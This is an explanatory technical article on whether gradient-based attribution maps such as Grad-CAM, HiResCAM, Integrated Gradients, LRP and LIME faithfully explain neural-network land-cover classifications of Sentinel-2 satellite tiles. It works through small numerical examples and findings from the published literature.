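# Whether gradient-based attribution maps can be trusted to explain neural-network land-cover classifications

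## Land-cover classification by neural networks and what an attribution map claims

Land-cover classification assigns classes such as forest, pasture or built-up land to areas of land, usually from satellite images. Strictly, land cover means what physically covers the ground (trees, water, asphalt) and land use means what people use the ground for (housing, grazing), though most class lists mix the two. A common tool is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image through layers of learned local filters and outputs one score per class. These networks contain millions of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network classified a particular image as pasture.

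An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a common attempt to fill that gap. It gives each pixel or region of the image a number for its contribution to a class score, and analysts usually display these numbers as a coloured overlay. Many methods derive the numbers from gradients, the rates at which the score changes when an input value or a value inside the network changes slightly. Whether to trust a map depends on what its numbers mean, which in turn depends on how the network processes an image.

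### From a tile to a class score

The European Sentinel-2 satellites record images in 13 spectral bands, from visible light to the shortwave infrared. Each band is an image channel that records radiation in one range of wavelengths. In *BigEarthNet*, Sumbul, Charfuelan and colleagues (2019) cut 590,326 patches from these images to train classifiers. Each patch is 1,200 m on a side, which gives 120 by 120 pixels in the bands with 10 m resolution, 60 by 60 in the 20 m bands and 20 by 20 in the 60 m bands. In *reBEN*, Clasen, Hackel and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the collection with newer labels and a better atmospheric correction, and kept 549,488 patches of the same size.

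Before training, they dropped the 60 m bands, which are used mainly for cloud screening and atmospheric correction. They resampled the 20 m bands to the 10 m grid by copying each value into four cells. Ten bands remain, so the network receives each tile as 120 × 120 × 10 = 144,000 numbers. Six of those bands hold no detail finer than 20 m, even if a heatmap on the 10 m grid looks sharper.

The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights that spans a few pixels in each direction and all the bands. The network places the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and moves on to the next spot. As an invented example, suppose a filter one pixel wide has weights of +1 for near infrared and −1 for red. Healthy grass reflects a lot of near infrared and little red, say 0.45 and 0.05, so the filter gives 0.40. Water,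 at 0.02 and 0.04, gives −0.02. The network then sets negative results to zero. The result at each position is the filter's activation there, which is 0.40 over the grass and 0 over the water. Training adjusts the weights until the activations help separate the classes.

Later layers apply filters to the activations of earlier ones, so they respond to combinations, such as a field edge beside a row of roofs. The grid also shrinks. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, a tile of 120 by 120 cells becomes 60, 30, 15, 8 and finally 4 cells across, so each final cell spans 300 m of ground. The network averages each of its final grids into a single number, weights these numbers separately for each class and adds them up. The sum is the class score, which a further formula converts into a probability, though people also call the converted number a class score. Averaging discards position, so showing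 where the evidence lay requires working backwards.

If raising the near-infrared value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the pasture score by 0.003, the gradient of the score at that pixel and band is 0.3. Training uses gradients to decide how to change the weights, while attribution methods hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the inputs or the activations. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a tile contains so much grass that the pasture probability has levelled off near 1, the gradient at every grass pixel can be close to zero, even though removing all the grass would greatly lower the score.

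These classifiers make many mistakes. In tests by Clasen and colleagues, ResNet-50 with Sentinel-2 images alone reached an average precision of 85.9% when they pooled all classes and 70.7% when they weighted every class equally. Average precision measures how well the scores rank tiles that contain a class above tiles that do not. The lower second figure means that the model does worse on rare classes. In the older BigEarthNet, *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) counts 176,546 images with the label "Mixed forest" and only 1,536 with "Beaches, dunes, sands". An analyst using such a model has good reason to want help finding its errors.

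### One label, several labels, or a label for every pixel

Scene classification gives one or more class labels to a whole tile. When a tile gets only one label, the class probabilities are usually made to add up to 1, so a pixel can raise the probability of "forest" just by lowering the score of "pasture". When a tile can have several labels, the network decides separately whether each class is present. The reBEN tiles can have several labels from a set of 19 classes, and one example tile is labelled both "Pastures" and "Urban fabric". An attribution map is computed for one class score, so at least two maps are worth examining for that tile.

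The alternative is per-pixel classification, which labels each of the 14,400 pixels in the same tile. According to Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Critical*, most practical uses of satellite data call for this dense output, and at 10 m resolution the world's land area comes to nearly 1.5 trillion pixels. A heatmap from a scene classifier looks confusingly like a per-pixel land-cover map, but its bright areas mark the pixels that raised the score for a class, whether or not they belong to that class. On the heatmap for "Pastures", these may include a hedge or a farmhouse beside the grass.

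A reference map, by contrast, records the class of each pixel, either drawn by annotators or taken from an existing land-cover product. The one in reBEN comes from the 2018 edition of CORINE Land Cover, a European inventory. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026), a newer dataset built on 12,000 reBEN images, describes the pixel masks as using CORINE's 44 detailed classes, while the labels of whole images use 19, so anyone who compares a heatmap with the masks may first have to merge classes. The shorter list exists because some CORINE classes are hard to describe accurately from Sentinel-2 images alone, as *BigEarthNet Dataset with A New Class-Nomenclature for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2020) reports. Even the 19 classes separate "Pastures" from "Natural grassland and sparsely vegetated areas", a distinction that depends partly on how people use the grass. When the pixels of a class are not enough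 to identify it, a network can still score well by using the surroundings.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an image, a model and a prediction, and returns a relevance score for every pixel in every band. The paper notes that people often combine the bands in practice. For the tile above, combining them reduces 144,000 scores to 14,400, and the analyst can no longer tell whether the near infrared or the red mattered.

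An attribution map is read as a claim about how much each pixel in a tile contributed to one model's score for one class. A pixel's contribution is relative to what the score would have been if the pixel had held something else. Some methods and tests make this comparison explicit with a baseline value that represents an absent feature. The claim does not cover whether the classification is right or what the causes are on the ground. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods in remote sensing, warns that researchers who explain black-box models can slip into causal claims that the method does not justify.

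People who call an attribution map trustworthy may mean several things. One is faithfulness, which is how far the map reflects what the model used. This is the hardest property to check because there is no ground truth for what a network uses internally, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In a randomisation test, they replace the model's learned weights with random ones and check that the map changes. In a removal test, they replace the highly ranked pixels and check that the class score falls more than when they replace other pixels. They may also measure robustness, which is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same.

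Plausibility is how closely the map matches what a person expects the model to use. An expert can judge it at a glance or by comparing the map with a reference map.

An attribution map is useful to an analyst if the analyst catches more wrong classifications with it than without it. This depends on the person as well as the map, and in particular on reliance, the person's observable tendency to follow the model's answer. A map that makes people more likely to follow the model's answer, whether right or wrong, does harm even if it is perfectly faithful.

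One mislabelled patch shows how an attribution map's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. Clasen and colleagues print a patch whose correct label is "Marine waters" but which the older BigEarthNet had labelled "Urban fabric". Suppose a network had learned from enough such labels to classify certain stretches of sea as "Urban fabric". A heatmap that highlighted the open water would look absurd to an expert, but it would be faithful and would expose the fault at once. If a different method applied to the same network highlighted a few bright specks that could pass for roofs or a jetty, that map would be plausible but unfaithful, and an analyst in a hurry might accept the wrong label because of it.

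A plausible attribution map is some evidence that the model has learned sensible cues and that the map is faithful, since the map should usually look sensible when both are true. It is not proof, because a method that only traces the visible structures in an image will produce plausible maps for good and bad models alike.

### Why satellite tiles are not photographs

Most attribution methods were first used on photographs of objects, where they are easy to check. In a photograph of a dog, the map should highlight the dog and not the lawn. Klotz and colleagues point out that a land-cover tile has no background. Every region belongs to some class, and grass may be the class the network is meant to identify.

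Land-cover classes also spread across the image. Rolf and colleagues give the range of targets in satellite images as less than 1 m, for a tree, to more than 1 km, for a forest. A network can recognise a dog by its face, but it recognises a field of crops by a texture that repeats over hundreds of pixels, and any part of that texture will do as well as any other. Klotz and colleagues give an example of measuring importance by covering parts of an image. The model gave a colour image from DeepGlobe, a set of satellite scenes, a probability of 0.90 for agricultural land. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the probability rose to 0.99. With most of the image covered, it was still 0.38.

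They offer two reasons, and the example does not show which applies. The first is that the rectangle was smaller than the farmland, so enough field remained to support the answer. The second is that black was a poor baseline value, because a field with a black hole in it is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and the model's output on such inputs is unreliable. Either way, low importance for one patch of field would not mean that the model ignored fields.

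Spectral bands make the second problem worse. A photograph has three channels, and black at least looks like darkness. But some near-infrared radiation is always present, and a zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning, so no value obviously represents "absent" in these channels. Sentinel-2 also records finer measurements, with 12 bits or 4,096 levels per value, compared with 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

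A single pixel at 10 m resolution covers 100 square metres of ground, which can include part of a roof, a strip of garden and some road. In the 20 m bands, a pixel covers 400 square metres. Some classes, such as "Complex cultivation patterns", are themselves mixtures, so even a perfect attribution map for one of them could not pick out a single kind of surface.

Rolf and colleagues observe that labels for satellite data are often created without reference to the particular image. Clasen and colleagues, for example, labelled reBEN by laying the polygons of the CORINE map over each tile. They kept a tile if at least 75% of its pixels had a class, so up to 3,600 of its 14,400 pixels may have none. When a heatmap disagrees with the reference map, the heatmap, the model or the reference map may be wrong.

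Some labels also tend to occur together because the land covers they describe are often neighbours, as when villages lie among pastures or harbours beside the sea. If most of the "Pastures" tiles in the training data contain a few farm buildings, a network may learn to use the buildings to predict the label, and it will score well until it is given a pasture without any. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, is called a shortcut. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to draw attribution maps, but an expert who judges a map by whether it looks right can miss a shortcut or see one that isn't there. When an attribution map for "Pastures" highlights farm buildings, the network may be using them as a shortcut, or the attribution method may be responding to their sharp edges.

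Unlike most photographs, a tile seen from above has no natural way up, so rotating it by 90 degrees doesn't change the land cover. Rolf and colleagues explain that ordinary CNNs may still score the rotated tile differently, because they were designed for photographs, in which orientation matters. An analyst can easily check a heatmap by rotating the tile and running the network again. If the score stays the same but the heatmap highlights different fields, something other than land cover has influenced the heatmap.

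### How researchers use the maps, and how rarely they test them

Höhl and colleagues searched three literature databases for work on explainable machine learning in remote sensing published between January 2017 and October 2023. They kept 147 of the 964 distinct papers they found and added 60 from their own libraries, for a total of 207. Land-cover monitoring was the largest group, with 34 papers, ahead of agriculture and natural hazards with 26 each. Methods that send gradients or similar quantities backwards through the network were prominent in the land-cover papers, especially class activation mapping methods such as the widely used Grad-CAM.

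The reviewers also sorted the papers by purpose. Most of them (127) aimed at least in part to assess whether a model is trustworthy and to look for its errors and biases, a purpose the reviewers call control. Yet only 16 studies (15 in another version of the review) tested the explanations themselves with quantitative measures. More than 90% of authors offered only anecdotal evidence, often a few hand-picked examples, and only one study, on crop models, asked users about the explanations.

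The count covers all of remote sensing, including many papers on tabular data and decision trees, and stops in October 2023. The 60 papers from the reviewers' own collections are not a systematic sample. These limits seem unlikely to turn 16 into a majority. The reviewers object to anecdotal evidence because of confirmation bias, in which people favour explanations that match their expectations and pass over the rest. This bias affects a hand-picked heatmap twice, first when the author picks it and again when the reader accepts it.

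Informal inspection of attribution maps can still help researchers improve a model. The review describes a study by Beker and colleagues, who trained a CNN on simulated radar data to detect volcanic ground deformation. In Grad-CAM maps on real data, they noticed patterns that triggered false detections and were missing from the simulation. They retrained the model on data containing such patterns, and its performance improved. The retraining tested the guess they had drawn from the maps, because the performance figures could have shown it to be wrong.

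Studies more often present attribution maps without testing them numerically. In *Interpretable Land-Use Classification Using ResNet18 and SmoothGradCAM++*, Jayanthi, Sathya and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer CNN on the UC Merced dataset, which has 100 aerial images for each of 21 land-use classes, at a resolution of one foot per pixel. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 91.0% once they preprocessed the images and added rotated, flipped and recoloured copies. They then drew heatmaps with SmoothGradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that averages over several noisy copies of the input. The heatmaps highlighted roads in freeway images and green areas in golf-course images, and the researchers took this as "validating the model's reliability and interpretability". They report no numerical test of the maps.

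The highlights that Jayanthi and colleagues saw are compatible with a sound model and a faithful map. But a freeway is the most conspicuous thing in a picture of a freeway, so a method that followed strong edges and ignored the model's weights would highlight it too. The one difficult case is more informative. The model confused "medium residential" with "dense residential", and for these errors the highlights overlapped and spread across the whole residential block. An expert would expect to see houses highlighted, so the maps are plausible. They may even be faithful, if the network decides by the general texture of roofs and gardens. But the houses would be highlighted whether the label was right or wrong, so the map would not help an analyst decide whether "medium residential" is wrong for a given tile.

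## Computing the map

Jayanthi and colleagues computed their freeway and golf-course heatmaps with one formula, and another formula applied to the same network could have highlighted different pixels. Every method below starts from a trained network with fixed weights, one tile and one class. S is the class score before the network converts it into a probability, and x_i is the input value for one pixel in one band. A forward pass runs the tile through the layers to compute the score. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the score back to the input and returns the gradients for all 144,000 values of a ten-band tile at once. The number of passes is a fair measure of how much computation a method needs.

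### The plain gradient

The simplest map assigns each input value the gradient of the class score, ∂S/∂x_i. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for single images and classes. For colour photographs, the method keeps only the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three channels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Doing the same on a ten-band tile discards both the band and the sign, so an analyst can't tell whether more near infrared would raise or lower the pasture score.

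The gradients amount to a linear model of the network that holds only very near this one tile. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what goes wrong with a function of a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The max(0, ·) step is the same one that CNNs use to set negative results to zero, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Yet x is the only input, and setting it to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. The pasture probability in the previous section levelled off in the same way. Taking the gradient of S instead of the probability removes one flat region, but the ReLUs inside the network can create others.

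The other common fault is speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph in tiny steps into a slightly noisy copy that no person could tell from the original. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the gradients at one pixel varied widely. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps whenever a hidden value crosses zero. They suspect that the specks come from meaningless local variation, but concede that the network might really depend on scattered pixels. Looking at the map cannot settle which explanation is right.

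### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives x_i × ∂S/∂x_i and takes almost no extra computation. For a purely linear score, this product is exactly the contribution of each value. The invented filter from the previous section, with weights of +1 for near infrared and −1 for red, gave 0.40 over grass. The product splits that into +0.45 from near infrared and −0.05 from red.

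Multiplying the gradient by the input means that an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which can never be highlighted if black is coded as 0. Water has the same problem in the near infrared. Suppose a network recognises water by its darkness there, with a gradient of −5 for the water score. A water pixel at 0.02 gets −0.1, and a grass pixel at 0.45 gets −2.25, so the pixels that make the tile look like water hardly appear on the map. (If the analyst has first subtracted each band's mean, pixels of average brightness disappear instead.) Sharp edges in the image also carry over into the map, even where the gradients have none. Multiplying by the input doesn't fix saturation either, because an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still gets an attribution of 0.

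### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

SmoothGrad attacks the speckle by averaging. It adds random noise to the tile n times, computes the gradient map for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

(1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂x_i, evaluated at x + noise

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well, and that the maps barely changed beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

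The evidence for SmoothGrad came from a visual inspection of 200 random photographs, in which its maps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient. This is evidence that the maps are plausible. The improvement was greatest for objects against a uniform background, but land-cover tiles have no background.

Noise can also push values out of the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%. Dark surfaces are especially likely to produce them. If a band runs from 0 to 0.5 and the noise level is 15%, the standard deviation is 0.075, and a water pixel at 0.02 turns negative in roughly 39% of the copies, although the training tiles contained no negative reflectance.

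SmoothGrad also does not help when the flat region is wide. In the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves x from 2 to below 1 only about 4 times in 10,000, so the average gradient stays near 0.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every hidden unit that the forward pass switched off. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The method still takes one forward and one backward pass, and it produces crisp maps.

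Guided backpropagation maps do not show the gradient. For example, if the score is S = max(0, x) − max(0, 3x), the gradient at x = 1 is 1 − 3 = −2, so raising x lowers the score. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative path and returns +1. Wang and colleagues list this inability to show negative influence as a clear drawback.

The maps also depend little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed people maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which one each map depicted. With guided backpropagation, participants chose correctly 44.44% of the time, no better than guessing. Two nearly identical maps would be of little use for a tile labelled both "Pastures" and "Urban fabric". Later tests with random weights raise a more serious doubt about whether these maps depend on the trained model at all.

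### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline image x′ that represents absent features, such as an all-black image. It blends from the baseline to the real image along a straight line, collects the gradients on the way and multiplies their average by the total change in each input value:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂S/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x

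In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

A computer approximates the average gradient along the line using a finite number of steps. With 5 equal steps, the example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps, each with its own forward and backward pass, to come within 5% of the exact value. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in score, as completeness requires, the analyst needs more steps.

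A map can satisfy completeness and still divide the total in a questionable way. Suppose a "harbour" score is the smaller of two numbers, the evidence for water (1) and the evidence for quays (3). From a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to water, because the water value is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, adds the two features in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature one half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose example this adapts by adding the harbour, acknowledge that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

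Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with formal conditions, or axioms, because experiments could not separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. They argued that their method was the only one of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. The proofs are sound, but none of the axioms guarantees that a black tile means "no land cover". Wang and colleagues caution that a method may satisfy the usual axioms and still explain nothing useful.

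The method's characteristic weakness is its baseline. A pixel that already equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much it affected the network's output. The line also passes through tiles at 10% or 20% of their normal brightness, which may be unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients from those tiles count as much as the rest. The next section covers the choice of baseline for satellite bands, along with the other settings.

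### Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a layer inside the network, usually near the end, where activations respond to larger patterns than single pixels. Each filter in the layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Write A_k for the grid of channel k and Z for the number of cells in it. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of S over all the cells of a channel to get one weight for that channel:

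α_k = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂S/∂A_k over all cells

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

map = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k)

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the tile and scales its values so that the highest is 1. Computing the map takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer.

Each of the last steps discards information. In ResNet-50 with a tile of 120 by 120 pixels, the final grid has 4 by 4 cells, so the heatmap spreads 16 values over 14,400 pixels, and its smooth contours come from interpolation. Scaling makes the brightest spot equally bright for a class with a high score and a class with a very low one. Removing negative values hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues had a practical reason to remove them, since keeping them raised the error in locating objects in photographs from 59.65%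 to 74.98%.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. Take one channel with a grid of 2 by 2 cells, written row by row:

- activations (4, 0; 0, 0)
- gradients (1, −1; 0, 0)

The average gradient over the four cells is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 4 at top left and 0 elsewhere. If the score is the sum of the four activations weighted by their gradients, then S = 4 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell.

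Averaging gradients can also highlight a location that contributed nothing. With activations (4, 4; 0, 0) and gradients (1, 0; 0, 0), the average weight is 0.25, so Grad-CAM highlights both upper cells equally. HiResCAM assigns them 4 and 0.

HiResCAM takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single linear layer follows the last grid, each product of activation and gradient in HiResCAM is one of the terms that the network adds up to get the score. They offer no such guarantee for either method when several layers follow the grid.

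LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, also multiplies cell by cell, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. If a cell has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1 in the first channel, and an activation of 3 and a gradient of −1 in the second, HiResCAM gives 4 − 3 = 1 and LayerCAM gives 4. LayerCAM therefore makes supporting evidence stand out, but overstates it wherever another channel counts against the class.

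Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, compared LayerCAM and HiResCAM on a network that detects seals in aerial photographs of Glacier Bay. The brightest pixel lay inside the box around a seal for 94.70% of 132 boxes with LayerCAM and 69.70% with HiResCAM. On its own, this measures plausibility. But when they masked the seals, the detector lost them in 97.33% of cases, so it evidently relied on them, and HiResCAM's misses look more like errors in the map than evidence that the detector relies on ice. HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold for this detector because it has several layers after the grid. It also detects small objects, so the figures may not carry over to a land-cover classifier.

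### Does averaging merge separate objects?

The two small grids above show that averaging the gradient can distort the map. It does so only if the gradient varies from cell to cell. In the most common kind of land-cover classifier, the gradient is the same in every cell at the layer where people usually compute Grad-CAM.

ResNet ends by averaging each final grid into one number, a step called global average pooling, and then applies one linear layer:

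S = b + Σ w_k × (1/Z) × (the sum of A_k over all cells)

If any one cell of channel k rises by a small amount d, the channel's average rises by d/Z and the score rises by w_k × d/Z, wherever the cell lies. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z at every position. With 16 cells and a weight of 0.8, it is 0.05 in every cell. Gradients that differ between cells, such as (1, −1; 0, 0), cannot occur with this pooling. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps, as Draelos and Carin prove. To compare the two methods on photographs, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

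On the altered ResNet-34, crowd workers mostly found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, rounder and better focused on the named object than the HiResCAM maps. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM better focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. The Grad-CAM maps looked better despite being less faithful, so a map's plausible appearance is not a reliable sign that it is faithful. This result is not evidence against using Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet.

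Klotz and colleagues apply the objection to satellite images. They imagine two objects of equal size that activate separate regions of one channel, with a different gradient in each region and zero gradient elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients into a single weight, so they conclude that the map can no longer separate the objects. As an illustration, they cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM found only one.

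Averaging gradients over the grid can lose the relative importance of two fields without merging them on the map. Suppose two fields occupy one cell each in a grid of four, with activations of 2 each and gradients of 3 and 1, and the gradient is zero in the other two cells. The averaged weight is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM shows two separate fields at 2 and 2, while the cell-by-cell product shows them at 6 and 2. This case cannot arise at the final grid of a ResNet, where the gradient is the same in every cell.

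The missing airplanes could have simpler causes. If one airplane has an activation of 10 and the rest have 2, the rest appear at a fifth of full brightness after scaling. On a coarse grid, several airplanes may share one cell. Both problems would affect HiResCAM just as much.

The argument against averaging does apply to other networks and layers:

| Where the analyst takes the gradient | Does it vary by position? | Does averaging lose information? | Are the cell-by-cell products exact parts of the score? |
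|---|---|---|---|
| Grid just before global average pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet) | No | No | Yes |
| Grid just before global average pooling, then several layers | No | No | Not in general |
| Last grid, then one linear layer without pooling | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Last grid, then several fully connected layers (VGG, AlexNet) | Usually | Yes | Not in general |
| Any earlier layer | Usually | Yes | Not in general |

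The second row follows from the same reasoning as the first. The layers after the pooling receive only the channel averages, so changing a channel's value by a given amount has the same effect at every position. If the software takes the gradient of the probability instead of S, the channel weights can change, but each weight still applies equally to every cell.

Whether the gradient varies across positions depends on the exact layer the analyst chooses. In a ResNet, the grid that enters the pooling is the output of the last block, after its final ReLU. If the analyst instead picks the last convolution inside that block, the gradient varies because the ReLU blocks it at some positions and not at others. It also varies in any earlier block that an analyst chooses for its finer grid.

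"Exact" here also means only that the map correctly identifies which cells of the final grid produced the score. Each cell responds to far more than the 300 m of ground beneath it, because convolutions combine neighbouring values. In ResNet-50, a final cell can in principle respond to the entire 1,200 m tile. A bright cell over a farmyard may therefore be activated partly by the pasture next door, and neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM would show this.

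### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backwards through the network, but they pass down shares of the score instead of ordinary gradients.

DeepLIFT compares the image with a baseline. It runs both through the network, records how much each unit's activation differs between the two, and divides the difference in score among the inputs accordingly. If Δz_st is the part of the change in unit t that comes from unit s below it, then s receives this share of t's relevance:

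Δz_st / (the sum of Δz over all units that feed t)

In the saturation example, x changes from 0 to 2, so 1 − x changes by −2. After the ReLU, the hidden unit changes by only −1, from 1 to 0. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Working back from the change in f gives x an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as Integrated Gradients. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

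The drawback of the shortcut is that ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but are wired differently, and DeepLIFT and LRP each gave the two networks different attributions. Part of such a map can therefore reflect how an engineer arranged the layers. The example does not show how much this matters in a real land-cover network.

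LRP needs no baseline image in its basic form. It starts with the score itself as the relevance of the output and shares it out in proportion to z_st, the amount that unit s contributed to unit t:

relevance of s = the sum over t of (z_st / the sum of z over all units that feed t) × relevance of t

If unit t has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. If they contributed 2 and −1, the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions, shrinks from 3 to 1, and they receive 12 and −6. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep such values from growing too large. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

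Wang and colleagues report that ε-LRP matches gradient times input up to a scaling factor when ε is negligible. In a ReLU network, this is because ε-LRP uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input where a backward pass uses the gradient, and the ratio and gradient are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. ε-LRP therefore has the same saturation problem. At x = 2 the hidden unit in the example is off, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 and x receives no attribution. ε-LRP does not step over the flat region here, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit both LRP and DeepLIFT with doing so. Other LRP variants use different sharing rules, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret an LRP map.

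Brightness is also hard to compare between classes, because LRP divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels. A total of 10 averages 0.1 per pixel over a village of 100 pixels, but 0.001 over farmland of 10,000 pixels. Klotz and colleagues show LRP maps of a scene with urban and agricultural land in which the farmland values are a small fraction of the urban ones. An analyst who put both maps on one colour scale might conclude that the network had hardly used the fields.

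### Occlusion and LIME

Two methods that need no gradients serve as the usual comparators. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one region of the image with a baseline value and records the drop in the score:

drop = S(original) − S(covered)

The mask then moves to the next position, and each pixel gets the average drop over all the masks that covered it. Covering a 120 by 120 pixel tile with a 12 by 12 pixel mask takes 100 forward passes without overlap, and 11,881 if the mask moves one pixel at a time. In the saturation example, replacing 2 with 0 correctly gives a drop of 1.

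Attribution methods can give different results when two regions carry the same evidence. Suppose the pasture score is S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2), with two fields at x_1 = x_2 = 1. Either field alone is enough for a full score, so covering one leaves the score at 1, and occlusion gives both fields zero. The plain gradient also gives both zero, while Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives each one half. Klotz and colleagues offered this kind of redundancy as one of two explanations for why a black rectangle did not lower the score of their farmland image.

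LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and switches random sets of them to a baseline value. It records the score each time and fits a simple model, often a linear one, in which each superpixel has a weight. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each altered image requires one forward pass, and analysts often use hundreds of images or more.

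LIME can in principle detect that two fields matter jointly, because some of its random images lack both, but in practice it fails when a class covers many superpixels. If ten superpixels show pasture, any one of them is enough for the network to predict pasture, and each has a 50% chance of being removed, only 1 random image in 1,024 lacks all ten. The score barely changes in the others, so the fitted weights are small and nearly equal. Klotz and colleagues point out that the few images that do change the score are also the furthest from the original, so LIME gives them less weight.

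Researchers nevertheless use occlusion to judge the gradient methods. Selvaraju and colleagues computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and other maps for 2,510 photographs, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, which they took as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But 0.254 is still weak agreement, and on a tile full of interchangeable fields, a low correlation could result from a flaw in the occlusion map.

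## Choosing settings for satellite images and handling disagreement between methods

Two analysts can run Integrated Gradients on the same tile and network and get different maps without either making a mistake. They may have explained different scores, used different baseline values or combined the bands differently. Software supplies defaults for most of these choices, and most of the defaults come from work on photographs.

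### The class and its score

Each class examined in a tile needs its own map, and the time this takes depends heavily on the method. On small colour tiles, Klotz and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for one Grad-CAM map and 28.63 seconds for one LIME map. At those speeds, maps for all 19 reBEN classes would take about 2 seconds with Grad-CAM and 9 minutes with LIME. An analyst who doubts a label needs at least two maps, one for the class the model chose and one for the class that seems right.

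The analyst must also choose between the score S and the probability p that the network computes from it. When each tile gets one label, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of the probability for class c involves the scores of all the classes:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ p_k × ∂S_k/∂x_i)

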